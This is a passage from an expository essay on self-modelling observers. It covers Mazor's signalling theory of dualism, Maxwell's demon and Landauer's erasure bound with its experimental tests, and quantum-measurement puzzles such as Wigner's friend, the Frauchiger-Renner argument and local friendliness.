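Mazor considers a simpler evolutionary story, in which dualism spread because it made groups cooperate. He objects that a selfish physicalist born into a tribe of dualists would exploit the others and have more children, so dualism would die out. Social preference removes this advantage, because nobody wants the physicalist as a partner. Mazor doubts that such an abstract belief could become innate in the time available, and prefers the version in which each person acquires it through self-deception.

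Unlike the others, Mazor's account explains why people think consciousness matters morally. It has more trouble explaining where the idea came from. Dualism can signal kindness only if people already associate an immaterial mind with deserving care, and the account assumes that they do. A self-model like Graziano's could supply the idea, and social pressure could then maintain it. Mazor says that the theories are compatible and that he has presented his own in its most radical form. He also notes that the studies linking dualism to helpfulness rely on what people say they would do, which may show only that they want to look helpful.

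The accounts make different predictions. If dualism is a signal, people should judge a stranger who says "the mind is just the brain" to be colder. They should also express more dualism when they are trying to seem kind, and less when they answer non-moral questions in private. If dualism comes from a self-model, an audience should make little difference, and dualism should vary with how people model their own attention, even among people equally good at reading others. An artificial agent could provide a cleaner test if it modelled its own attention but had never read human writing and had never had anyone to impress. If it described its attention as non-physical, signalling couldn't be the reason. Language models can't settle this, because they learned to describe minds from human writing. Mazor and Lucius Caviola are now testing some of the predictions specific to signalling.

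## Maxwell's demon and the cost of its memory

Physicists have also had trouble treating a reasoner as part of the physical world. For more than a century they argued over Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seemed able to break the second law of thermodynamics. The usual explanation is that the demon seemed to break the law only because physicists had left its memory out of the calculation.

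### The second law

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy, or disorder, of a closed system never decreases on average. So no engine can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature, turn all of it into work and leave everything else unchanged. For example, a ship can't power itself by cooling the sea, although the sea holds plenty of energy.

The second law of thermodynamics rests on probability. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can see from outside, and a gas spreads through a box because nearly all its possible arrangements are spread out. The chance of finding every molecule in the left half of the box is 1 in 2 for a single molecule, but about 1 in 10³⁰ for 100 molecules.

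In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that could take advantage of such chances. Norton (2016), in *The Worst Thought Experiment*, quotes Maxwell's later description of a being who "can follow every molecule in its course". This demon operates a small door between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. It lets only fast molecules through in one direction and only slow ones in the other, so one chamber warms while the other cools. The demon apparently does no work to create this temperature difference, which could then run an engine.

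### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box, with surroundings that keep it at a temperature T. The demon repeats four steps:

1. It slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule in one half.
2. It observes which half the molecule is in and records "left" or "right".
3. It attaches a weight so that the partition lifts the weight as it moves towards the empty half. The molecule pushes the partition to the end of the box and draws heat from the surroundings to replace the energy it gives up.
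4. It removes the partition.

A single molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As the volume grows from V/2 to V, the work is

∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2.

At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle. Lifting an apple by a metre would take about 350 billion billion cycles. But the demon can repeat the cycle as often as it likes, and the second law rules out even a tiny net gain in work if it recurs reliably.

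The demon must know which way to attach the weight. According to Still (2017), in *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations*, Szilard had already seen that the demon must keep this knowledge until the work is done, so the engine needs a memory as well as a measurement.

### Including the memory

At the end of the cycle, the box is as it was, the weight is higher and the surroundings have lost heat. But the demon's memory, which was blank, now holds "left" or "right". If the memory has room for only one bit, the demon must reset it before the next cycle.

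In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that resetting a memory unavoidably releases heat. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains why. The basic laws of motion are reversible, so two different states of a closed system can never turn into the same state. A reset turns both "left" and "right" into "blank", so the difference between them must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of atoms in the surroundings. For a bit that is equally likely to be "left" or "right", this releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is Landauer's bound. The demon therefore has to do at least as much work to reset its memory as it gained.

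The table shows the entropy through an ideal cycle, in units of k ln 2. The figures for the surroundings are changes since the start of the cycle.

| Moment | Gas and memory | Surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition in, memory blank | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Side recorded | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight lifted, partition out | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Memory reset | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Recording the side adds no entropy, because the molecule and the memory always agree and there are still only two possibilities. After the weight rises, the molecule could be in either half regardless of what the memory holds, so there are four possibilities. Someone who leaves out the memory counts the gas's entropy as 1 throughout, so their total falls from 1 to 0 in the third row and the second law seems to fail.

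A larger memory only delays the point when the demon must use energy to erase it. A demon with a blank gigabyte could run 8 billion cycles and gain about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules before it ran out of space. Limited capacity restricts what an agent can learn, and it also forces this demon to erase its records.

Bennett adds that a machine can, in principle, erase one of two copies known to be identical without dissipating energy, because it can subtract one from the other and reverse the step later. Just after the measurement, the molecule's position is a second copy of the demon's record. The demon could use it to clear its memory without dissipating energy, but then it wouldn't know where to attach the weight. Raising the weight destroys the second copy, so the demon can no longer clear its memory this way.

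### A demon that seems never to erase

In *Exorcist XIV*, the philosophers of science Earman and Norton (1999) devised a demon that seems to reset its memory without the heat normally released by erasure. Its memory has two states, L and R, and L also serves as the blank state. If the molecule is on the left, the demon runs one routine and the memory stays at L. If the molecule is on the right, the demon runs another routine that ends by resetting the memory from R to L. Each routine runs for only one memory state, so neither has to erase an unknown bit.

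Bennett replies that each routine is reversible but the combination isn't. Both routines end by returning to the same first instruction, after which nothing in the demon shows which one it ran. Because two states have merged into one, the demon must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of heat at that point, even though its program contains no command to erase.

Researchers still disagree about whether the demon must increase the entropy of its surroundings when it measures or when it erases its memory. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) argues that the increase comes from measurement. But part of the disagreement is about which operations count as measurement and which count as erasure. *Impact of Information on Quantum Heat Engines* (2025) points out that setting a memory to a particular result is physically the same operation as Landauer's reset. A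 demon with a blank memory can measure without this entropy increase and put it off until erasure, but a demon that writes over an old result causes the increase as it measures.

### Measuring the heat of erasure

Landauer's bound went untested for about fifty years, until a French group published the first direct test in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The group's memory was a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser that jumped rapidly between two spots held the bead in one of two wells, which stood for 0 and 1.

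To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards 0, and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure wherever the bead started. Slower erasure released less heat, and a curve that approaches Landauer's bound fitted the averages well:

heat = 0.69 kT + 8.15 kT / (duration in seconds)

This gives about 1.5 kT for a 10-second push and 0.96 kT for a 30-second one. When Bérut and colleagues let the fit determine the limit for very slow erasure, they got 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical 0.693 kT.

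The agreement is good but not a precise confirmation, because each point had an error of about 0.15 kT and the averages include only the runs in which the bead ended in the right well. The group calculated the heat from the bead's path. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) explains that this method avoids having to measure some 10⁻²¹ joules directly. The bound applies only to the average heat, and in some runs the bead released less than the bound because random knocks from the water pushed it the right way.

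### An electronic demon that warms up

In *On-chip Maxwell's demon as an information-powered refrigerator*, Koski, Kutvonen and colleagues (2015) describe a demon they built whose own heating they could observe. Electrons cross a tiny metal island one at a time, and a second island beside it acts as the demon. When an electron arrives, the demon responds with a positive charge that makes it harder for the electron to leave. When the electron leaves, the demon responds with a negative charge that makes it harder for the next one to enter. Every electron the demon acts on this way has to climb an energy barrier, and it takes the energy from the circuit's heat.

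Current normally warms the metal it flows through, but here the circuit cooled. Koski and colleagues estimate that, at the best setting, the circuit lost heat at about 6 attowatts (an attowatt is 10⁻¹⁸ watts) while the demon gave off about 19. About 4 million electrons crossed each second, and the demon caught about 52% of them. Someone who monitored only the circuit would have seen its entropy fall, an apparent violation of the second law.

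The net 13 attowatts of heat came from the voltage that drove the current. *Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) therefore compares the device to a refrigerator with its battery inside, which cools the battery along with the food and releases the heat into the room. The comparison explains where the energy comes from, while Koski and colleagues analyze what it is used for. They calculate that, at low voltages, the demon's heat matched the information it gained to within 15%.

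### Erasing for less than the bound

A recent experiment shows how easy it is to leave a memory out of the energy accounting. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) stored a bit in the position of a microscopic vibrating beam. A controller pulled the beam left or right depending on which side of the midpoint it was on. When the controller switched exactly at the midpoint, slow erasure took as much energy as Landauer's bound requires. When it switched slightly late, the energy fell to 78% of the bound.

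The late switch drains energy from the beam at each crossing, which cools it. But to switch late, the controller has to store which side the beam came from, and the 78% leaves out the energy this memory requires. Dago and Bellon consider an extreme delay, in which the beam never changes sides until the two wells merge. The measured work would then be zero, but erasing the controller's record would take unmeasured work exactly equal to Landauer's bound.

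Other recent results also need careful reading. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) reports very low energy use, but explains that the device can't serve as a memory at those settings, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply. In *Extracting work from hidden degrees of freedom* (2026), the environment retained traces of its earlier contact with the system, and the experimenters extracted work from this record.

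### Whether the explanation is circular

Earman and Norton's main objection is that any attempt to defeat the demon by appealing to information faces a dilemma, whose two sides Norton calls "sound" and "profound". This objection doesn't depend on their modified demon.

- Suppose the demon and the gas together form an ordinary thermal system. The second law already covers them, so the demon must fail, but only because the argument assumed it would.
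- Suppose they don't. The argument then needs a new physical principle about information, with independent evidence for it.

Bennett concedes that the objection has some merit and that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but he defends the principle as an explanation. People who hear about the demon want to know exactly where it fails, and saying that it would break the second law doesn't tell them. The principle also corrected a common belief, held by several eminent physicists, that every measurement must dissipate about kT of energy. Bennett argues that the unavoidable dissipation comes from destroying information rather than acquiring it.

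This seems a fair defence of the principle as an explanation, but it requires abandoning any claim that the principle independently supports the second law. However, the argument from reversible motion starts from a premise other than the second law, and Norton's own *The Simplest Exorcism of Maxwell's Demon* also assumes reversible laws for the gas and demon together. Both sides therefore treat the demon as a physical object, but they disagree about whether it helps to describe what happens inside it as information.

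On either view, the original mistake was to let the demon act on the molecules from outside, like a Cartesian agent. This is probably the clearest case of a difficulty in physics caused by leaving out a reasoner's hardware. But the physicists left out an imaginary reasoner's memory, which doesn't show that they modeled themselves poorly.

### Paying to remember useless things

An agent can safely ignore Landauer's bound when making practical decisions. The warehouse robot has to release only about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules to erase a gigabyte, and Bennett notes that almost all real computing uses far more energy than the bound requires. But the same physics also sets a minimum on the energy an agent wastes when it chooses poorly what to remember.

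Still considers a demon that may record more than it needs. At a single temperature, the work it wastes per cycle is at least

kT × (information recorded − information useful for extracting work)

where one bit counts as ln 2. Suppose the demon records which third of the box the molecule is in. That costs at least kT ln 3. If the answer is "left" or "right", the demon can extract kT ln 2 as before. But the middle third straddles the partition, so one time in three the record gives no clue which half is empty. A more detailed record than Szilard's therefore yields less work.

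The table gives these limits in units of kT at 300 K. The last column uses Still's formula for an engine that makes its record at 300 K but extracts work at 600 K. This temperature difference lets the engine produce net work without breaking the second law.

| What the demon records | Least cost | Most work | Least waste | Best profit with extraction at 600 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
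| Which half | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Which third | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.64 | −0.17 |
| Which quarter | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

At a single temperature, a demon that records nothing wastes as little as one that records the right half. Avoiding waste is therefore a reason to be selective about what to record, but not a reason to have a memory at all. With two temperatures, recording the right half is the only choice in the table that produces net work.

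An earlier paper, *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still et al., 2012), proves a result about any system, such as a molecule in a cell, that responds to a changing signal. The work wasted as the signal changes equals kT times the difference between the information the system holds about the signal's present value and the information it holds about the next one. The paper calls this difference "useless nostalgia".

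Suppose a system perfectly records the present value of a signal that has two equally common values. If each new value is random, the record predicts nothing and the system wastes 0.69 kT per step. If the signal stays the same 90% of the time, the waste falls to about 0.33 kT. If the signal always flips, the record is out of date after every step but still predicts the next value perfectly, so the system wastes nothing.

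These energy requirements come from proofs, not laboratory measurements. The 2012 proof assumes that the system has no effect on the signal. That may hold for a sensor that only receives signals, but the warehouse robot changes what its camera records next whenever it turns a wheel.

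## An observer inside the system it measures

Physicists resolved the apparent violation of the second law by counting the memory of Maxwell's demon as part of the system. In quantum mechanics, including the observer causes problems, although the theory makes excellent predictions when the observer stays outside the calculation. Some of these problems are not specific to quantum mechanics, because any observer inside a system has a limited view of it.

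### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. In outline, the proof needs three assumptions:

1. The state of the whole system fixes the state of the observer.
2. Whatever the observer concludes about the whole depends only on the observer's own state, such as the position of a needle or the contents of a memory.
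3. At least two different states of the whole leave the observer in the same state.

In both states from the third assumption, the observer itself is in the same state, so it draws the same conclusion and can't tell the two apart.

The third assumption usually holds for the same reason that the warehouse robot's memory couldn't track both itself and the warehouse. Suppose a sealed box contains a coin and a dial with four positions, and the dial is the observer. The box has 4 × 2 = 8 states but the dial has only four readings, so each reading corresponds to two states of the box.

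The dial can be wrong even though it has enough positions to describe the coin. If it simply points to H or T, the box has four states, and the dial is wrong in two of them. A dial pointing to H is in the same position whether the coin shows heads or tails, so its position can't reveal a mistake. Someone outside the box can spot the mismatch by looking at the dial and the coin together. Repeated measurements don't solve the problem, because any record of earlier measurements is part of the dial's present state. The dial may still hold correct information about the box at an earlier time, as Wolpert's laptop did.

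Breuer's result applies to both classical and quantum systems, deterministic or not. It would fail only if the laws of nature guaranteed that the dial always matched the coin, since the box would then have only two possible states. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) objects that nobody should have expected an instrument's state to reveal the state of everything, including itself, so the practical consequences are unclear. That objection seems fair for ordinary instruments, because a technician can check them against others.

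In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) reaches a similar limit with a diagonal argument, the kind also used to show that self-forecasts can fail. He proves that an observer can't perfectly observe whether its own observations are accurate. A second observer could check the first, but would have the same problem checking itself.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derives limits on any device that observes, predicts or remembers. He attributes these limits to the device being part of the universe it makes inferences about. For instance, no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, his counterpart of a universal computer. Of his results, those about devices that work with probabilities most resemble the impossibility results of quantum mechanics.

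### Superposition

In classical physics a measurement reveals a value that was already there, and it need hardly disturb the thing measured, as Fiorentino and Weigert (2026) point out. Quantum measurements are different, and an electron's spin is the simplest example. A device that measures spin vertically always gives one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition of the two, written

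a × up + b × down

where a and b are numbers called amplitudes. The probability of each result is the square of its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative (or even complex, though ordinary numbers are enough for everything below).

The two superpositions that matter most are "plus", (up + down)/√2, and "minus", (up − down)/√2. Measuring either one gives "up" half the time and "down" half the time, because 1/√2 and −1/√2 both square to 1/2. But if the device is turned on its side, plus always gives "right" and minus always gives "left".

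| Electron | Chance of "up" | Chance of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Plus combination | 50% | 100% |
| Minus combination | 50% | 0% |
| Either up or down, nobody knows which | 50% | 50% |

The sideways measurement therefore distinguishes a superposition from plain ignorance, because amplitudes add before being squared and so can reinforce or cancel each other. Physicists call this interference.

Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how a system's state changes. While nobody measures the system, its state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. This equation is linear, so a superposition of two starting states turns into the same superposition of the states they would each become. When somebody measures the system, its state jumps to one of the possible results, a change physicists call collapse, and the probability of each result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude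 in the superposition.

### Two rules for one device

The measurement problem appears when one asks which rule applies to the measuring device. If an up electron moves the device's needle to "up" and a down electron moves it to "down", then by the first rule the plus combination leads to

(up, needle at "up" + down, needle at "down") / √2

The first rule doesn't produce a single reading, but under the second the needle ends up in one position. Both rules should apply to the device, the first because it is made of atoms and the second because it measures. *Decoherence and definite outcomes* (2012) recounts a proof that linear change can't produce definite readings, even if the instrument makes occasional errors.

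In practice, physicists draw a line between the system and the observer, and use the second rule wherever something crosses it. Grinbaum (2013), in *Quantum Observer and Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes that whatever counts as the observer has no quantum description and lies outside the theory. The observer is again a Cartesian agent, but here the textbook theory requires the separation.

Physicists can draw the line between system and observer in different places. One may put only the electron on the system's side, and another may add the device or even the observer's eye. *Bohr and von Neumann on the Universality of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) describes how John von Neumann's mathematics made the line's exact position a matter of convention, and how Niels Bohr then used this to defend describing instruments in the language of classical physics. The predictions stay the same when the line moves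 because air, light and heat carry away traces of the position of the device's needle. This process, decoherence, makes interference between two needle positions practically impossible to detect.

An observer that leaves itself out of its quantum description loses nothing in ordinary work and has far less to write down. A general quantum state of 300 two-valued parts takes 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so even a very small observer couldn't write down its own state.

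Aerts thinks any theory that also describes how its own predictions are observed faces a choice. It can treat observation as different from every other interaction, as textbooks do, without a clear rule for what counts as an observation. Or it can treat observation like any other interaction and accept that some questions about the observer can't be answered from inside the system.

### Everett's machine with a memory

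In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett treated them alike. He described observers as physical systems with a memory, which could be "automatically functioning machines, possessing sensory apparatus and coupled to recording devices" (quoted in Grinbaum). He applied the first rule to everything, including these machines.

Suppose the machine measures the same electron twice and writes down both results. The final state is

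a × (up, memory "up, up") + b × (down, memory "down, down")

In each part of this state, the machine's memory records the same result every time, never "up, down", exactly as if the first measurement had collapsed the electron. If a second machine measures the electron and the two machines' records are compared, they agree in each part. Everett could therefore drop the collapse rule and the line between system and observer. In the version that later physicists named the many-worlds interpretation, each part is a world.

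*Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer, 1996) explains why such a machine wouldn't notice the other parts. The electron and memory together could be in the plus combination, the minus combination, or one definite but unknown state. In all three cases, the memory by itself reads "up" half the time. As with the dial and the coin, the difference lies in how the memory relates to the electron, which the memory alone can't show. The measuring device therefore can't determine whether its joint state with the electron contains interference, and may systematically mistake a superposition for a collapsed state.

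Everett's account leaves two questions open. One is what probability means if every result occurs. Suppose the squares of the amplitudes are 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down. After ten measurements on fresh electrons there are 1,024 different records, and about two thirds of them contain four, five or six ups. But real experiments average 6.7 ups. Everett recovered the right figure by weighting each record by the square of its amplitude, and critics ask why a record's weight should matter to a machine that holds it.

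This kind of puzzle can arise without quantum mechanics. If engineers copied the warehouse robot's memory into three new robots, two in red rooms and one in a green room, a complete physical description of all three could still leave open what the original should expect to see.

The other question is what the memory records. When the amplitudes are equal, the combined state of electron and memory can also be written as

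(right, memory "right" + left, memory "left") / √2

where memory "right" is itself a superposition of "up" and "down". The two descriptions are mathematically identical, so the state alone doesn't say which kind of record the machine has. Decoherence helps, because the surroundings pick up traces of "up" and "down" and not of the alternatives. But one still has to say why traces in the surroundings should decide what a machine experiences.

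### Wigner's friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner described a sharper case in 1961. His friend measures an electron in a sealed laboratory and sees, for example, up. For the friend the electron has collapsed to up. Wigner is outside and treats the friend as part of the system, so he assigns the laboratory the state

(up, friend saw up + down, friend saw down) / √2

If he opens the door and asks, the friend tells him a result and they agree from then on. *Limits of Absoluteness of Observed Events in Timelike Scenarios* (2025) points out that in this simple version the two descriptions never lead to observably contradictory predictions.

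With unlimited technology, Wigner could instead test the whole laboratory for the plus combination, just as the sideways device tests an electron. The test would succeed every time if quantum theory applies to the friend, but only half the time if the friend's look collapsed the state. Before the test, the friend could slip a note under the door that reads "I have seen one definite result", without saying which. The note is the same in both parts of the superposition, so it wouldn't spoil the test.

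Wigner found it absurd that his friend might be in such a state, and concluded that a conscious observer must play a different role from an inanimate device. Few physicists accept this conclusion. But a successful test and an honest note would be hard to interpret together, since the friend would report a single outcome while the test would show both parts of the state still present.

Other measurements on the laboratory would change the friend's memory. *Wigner's friend's memory and the no-signaling principle* (2023) argues that the friend couldn't be aware of this change in extended versions of the experiment, because people could use that awareness to send messages that the no-signaling principle forbids. An observer's self-model may therefore have to leave out a change to the observer's own memory.

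Nobody can run the test on a person, because that would require keeping every atom in the room from leaving a trace outside. One proposal therefore replaces the friend with a human-level AI running on a quantum computer, whose operations are reversible in principle.

### Frauchiger and Renner's argument

Wigner and his friend disagree about a state, but neither is certain of something the other knows to be false. Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner's *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself* (2018) describes agents who do become certain of contradictory things. An earlier version from 2016 concluded that no single-world interpretation of quantum theory can be consistent. *Wigner and his many friends* (2019) recounts how Frauchiger and Renner softened this to the claim that quantum theory can't be straightforwardly extended to complex systems.

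The argument has two friends, Charlie and Debbie, in separate sealed laboratories. Alice can measure the whole of Charlie's laboratory and Bob the whole of Debbie's. (The names are borrowed from a later experiment.)

1. Charlie tosses a quantum coin that gives heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3.
2. If he sees heads, he sends Debbie an electron with spin down. If he sees tails, he sends her one in the plus combination of down and up.
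3. Debbie measures whether the electron is up or down.
4. Alice tests Charlie's laboratory for plus (heads + tails) or minus (heads − tails).
5. Bob tests Debbie's laboratory for plus (down + up) or minus (down − up).

After the third step, the state of the two laboratories has three parts with equal amplitudes:

(heads, down + tails, down + tails, up) / √3

Suppose Alice gets minus. She can reason as follows.

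- The first two parts make up "heads + tails" with the electron down. That combination always gives Alice plus, so a minus can come only from the third part. Debbie must have seen up.
- Charlie sends a down electron after heads, so if Debbie saw up, she is certain that Charlie saw tails.
- If Charlie saw tails, he sent the plus combination, which leaves Debbie's laboratory in the state "down + up". He is certain that Bob will get plus.

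By putting these together, Alice becomes certain that Bob will get plus. But the amplitude for both Alice and Bob getting minus is

(1/√3) × (1/√2) × (1/√2) × (1 − 1 + 1) = 1/√12

and its square is 1/12. About one run in twelve, then, Alice is certain that Bob will get plus and Bob gets minus.

Frauchiger and Renner derive the contradiction from three assumptions. Under Q, an agent can be certain of whatever quantum theory predicts with probability 1, even about systems that contain other agents. Under C, an agent can be certain of anything that another agent using the same theory is certain of. Under S, a measurement has a single result, so nobody can be certain both that Bob gets plus and that he doesn't. They sort the main interpretations by which assumption each one violates.

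| Interpretation | What it holds | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | Large systems really do collapse, by a physical process | Q |
| Bohm's theory, applied to the whole universe | Particles always have positions, guided by a wave | Q |
| Many worlds | Every result occurs | S |
| Copenhagen, relational quantum mechanics, QBism | Quantum states or results belong to an observer's perspective | C |

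They leave open whether many worlds keeps the other two assumptions.

Several critics say one of the agents makes a mistake. *Quantum theory can consistently describe the use of itself in Frauchiger-Renner's Gedankenexperiment* (2022) argues that an agent predicts Bob's result from a quantum state that leaves out another agent's measurement, so the agent can't justifiably apply Q at that step.

The calculation supports at least part of this complaint. Alice gets minus one time in six. She should then assign the state "up" to Debbie's laboratory, which means Bob gets minus half the time, so the probability that both get minus is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Alice's own calculation never makes her certain about Bob's result. She becomes certain only by adopting Charlie's conclusion, which he drew from a record of tails that her measurement has since scrambled.

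This mistake could lose Alice money. Suppose that after getting minus, she can take a bet that pays her 1 if Bob gets plus and costs her 10 if he doesn't. She accepts because of her borrowed certainty that Bob will get plus, but her average payoff is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. If she used the full state, she would refuse and get 0, so her decision loss is 4.5.

Charlie treats the coin as having landed tails and leaves himself out of the calculation, while Alice's measurement acts on him as a quantum system. If he modelled himself as Alice does, he would have to include the part of the state in which he saw heads, and so give weight to something that, as far as he can tell, didn't happen.

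### Local friendliness

In *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2020), Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues built on an earlier argument by Časlav Brukner to prove a theorem that doesn't rely on what anyone infers. The theorem therefore makes it much harder to escape the paradox by giving agents better rules for reasoning about each other.

Charlie and Debbie, in their sealed laboratories, now each measure one particle of an entangled pair. Their results are correlated in a way that neither particle's own state explains. In *A possibilistic no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*, Haddara and Cavalcanti (2022) divide the assumptions into two, together called local friendliness.

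- Absoluteness of observed events: if an observer sees a result, that result is a fact for everyone and not just relative to that observer.
- Local agency: an intervention can't influence anything outside its future light cone, which is the set of events that a signal no faster than light could reach from it.

Each result is +1 or −1. Charlie gets c and Debbie gets d. Alice then either opens the door and asks Charlie for c, or reverses his measurement entirely and measures his particle along a different direction, with result a. Bob has the same choice with Debbie, and if he makes his own measurement, he gets b.

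Consider the runs in which Alice and Bob both reverse the friends' measurements. If observed events are absolute, all four results occurred, even though c and d have left no trace. Then

c×d + c×b + a×d − a×b = c×(d + b) + a×(d − b)

Since d and b are each +1 or −1, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The total is then 2 or −2 in every run, so its average can't be more than 2.

Nobody can compare all four results in these runs, but local agency makes the average testable. Alice's choice can't affect c, d or b, and Bob's can't affect c, d or a. So the average of c×d must be the same as in runs where both of them ask, and the average of c×b must be the same as in runs where Alice asks and Bob reverses.

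For suitable directions, quantum theory predicts that the first three averages are 0.71 and the last is −0.71, for a total of about 2.83. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, give the same figures for Bell's theorem of 1964, and experiments have confirmed violations of the limit of 2 in ordinary Bell tests. Bell had to assume hidden variables that explain the correlations locally, whereas this theorem assumes only that observed results are real and that choices affect nothing outside their future. *Connecting extended Wigner's friend arguments and noncontextuality* (2024) explains that this notion of locality is strictly weaker than Bell's, which makes the theorem a stronger constraint on physical theories.

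*Adlam's Frame* (2026) lists the remaining possibilities: quantum theory fails at some scale, observed events are not absolute, or some correlations are nonlocal, run backwards in time or fix in advance what experimenters choose. One could also deny that an outsider can undo an observer's measurement, an assumption that *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) states separately.

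Bong and colleagues' experiment exceeded the local friendliness limits, but its "friend" was the path of a photon. Few people would call that an observer, so the experiment tests the quantum predictions but doesn't show that they hold for anything that remembers or reasons. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) explores using quantum computers to create a more substantial friend.

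The contradiction is robust across different versions of the argument. Haddara and Cavalcanti derive one using only claims about what is possible, without probabilities. *Extended Wigner's friend paradoxes do not require nonlocal correlations* (2023) constructs another without Bell-type correlations, though it needs a further assumption. The thesis *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) describes local friendliness as a version of Frauchiger and Renner's argument that doesn't depend on the devices' inner workings.

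In *Wigner's Frame* (2025), Emily Adlam tries to dissolve the problem. "Up" means something only relative to a frame of reference, such as the walls of a laboratory. Adlam argues that a laboratory isolated well enough for these experiments can't share a frame with the people outside, and that quantum theory doesn't apply to quantities defined in frames whose relative orientation is indefinite. Charlie's result could then be an absolute fact even though the quantum prediction fails.

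This proposal is attractive because it identifies something physical that both Wigner and his friend left out. However, it limits where quantum theory applies, so it accepts one of the theorem's options and gives a reason for it. The proposal is also easier to understand for directions in space than for a friend who reads a number in a quantum computer's memory.

### Whether the observer's self-model is to blame

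There is some reason to suspect that these puzzles come from a simplified self-model. Physicists use both rules every day, and the rules conflict only when someone asks which one covers the observer. In Frauchiger and Renner's argument, the false certainty starts with an agent who leaves himself out of his model. Szangolies (2020), in *The Quantum Rashomon Effect*, builds a simpler version with three agents and no entanglement, and proposes that their accounts can't be united because the agents fail to allow for limits on the information available about any system. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) treats quantum theory itself as what physics looks like to observers who must represent a world that includes them. It compares such observers to a quine, a program that outputs its own source code.

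But limits on self-knowledge are not enough to produce quantum mechanics. Breuer's theorem also applies to the dial and the coin. The dial can't register whether its own reading is correct, yet there is no paradox, because the coin shows heads or tails regardless and anyone who opens the box can see which. Since both cases share this restriction, it can't explain why the quantum case is different.

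*Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* raises a related objection to the physicist Carlo Rovelli's use of Breuer's theorem to explain why an observer finds a definite result. Even if observers can't fully describe interactions they take part in, it isn't clear how this limit on their knowledge could change what physically happens. The limit also doesn't explain why the results have the probabilities they do.

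The local friendliness result is even harder to attribute to a self-model. The theorem explicitly includes the friends as physical systems, and its arithmetic doesn't depend on what they know about themselves. Charlie could have a perfect description of his own brain, supplied from outside, and the sum of the four products would still be 2 or −2 if all four results were facts. Quantum theory would still predict an average of 2.83.

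How much the self-model explains therefore depends on which interpretation is right. If Everett's interpretation is right, the world contains both results, and a machine finds only one because its memory can't register the rest of the state. The simplified self-model then accounts for the appearance of collapse, though not for the probabilities. If collapse theories are right, the first rule is wrong for large systems, and the friend who reports a single result describes the laboratory better than Wigner does. Wigner's test for the plus combination could distinguish the two, since it would succeed every time under Everett's interpretation and about half the time under collapse theories.
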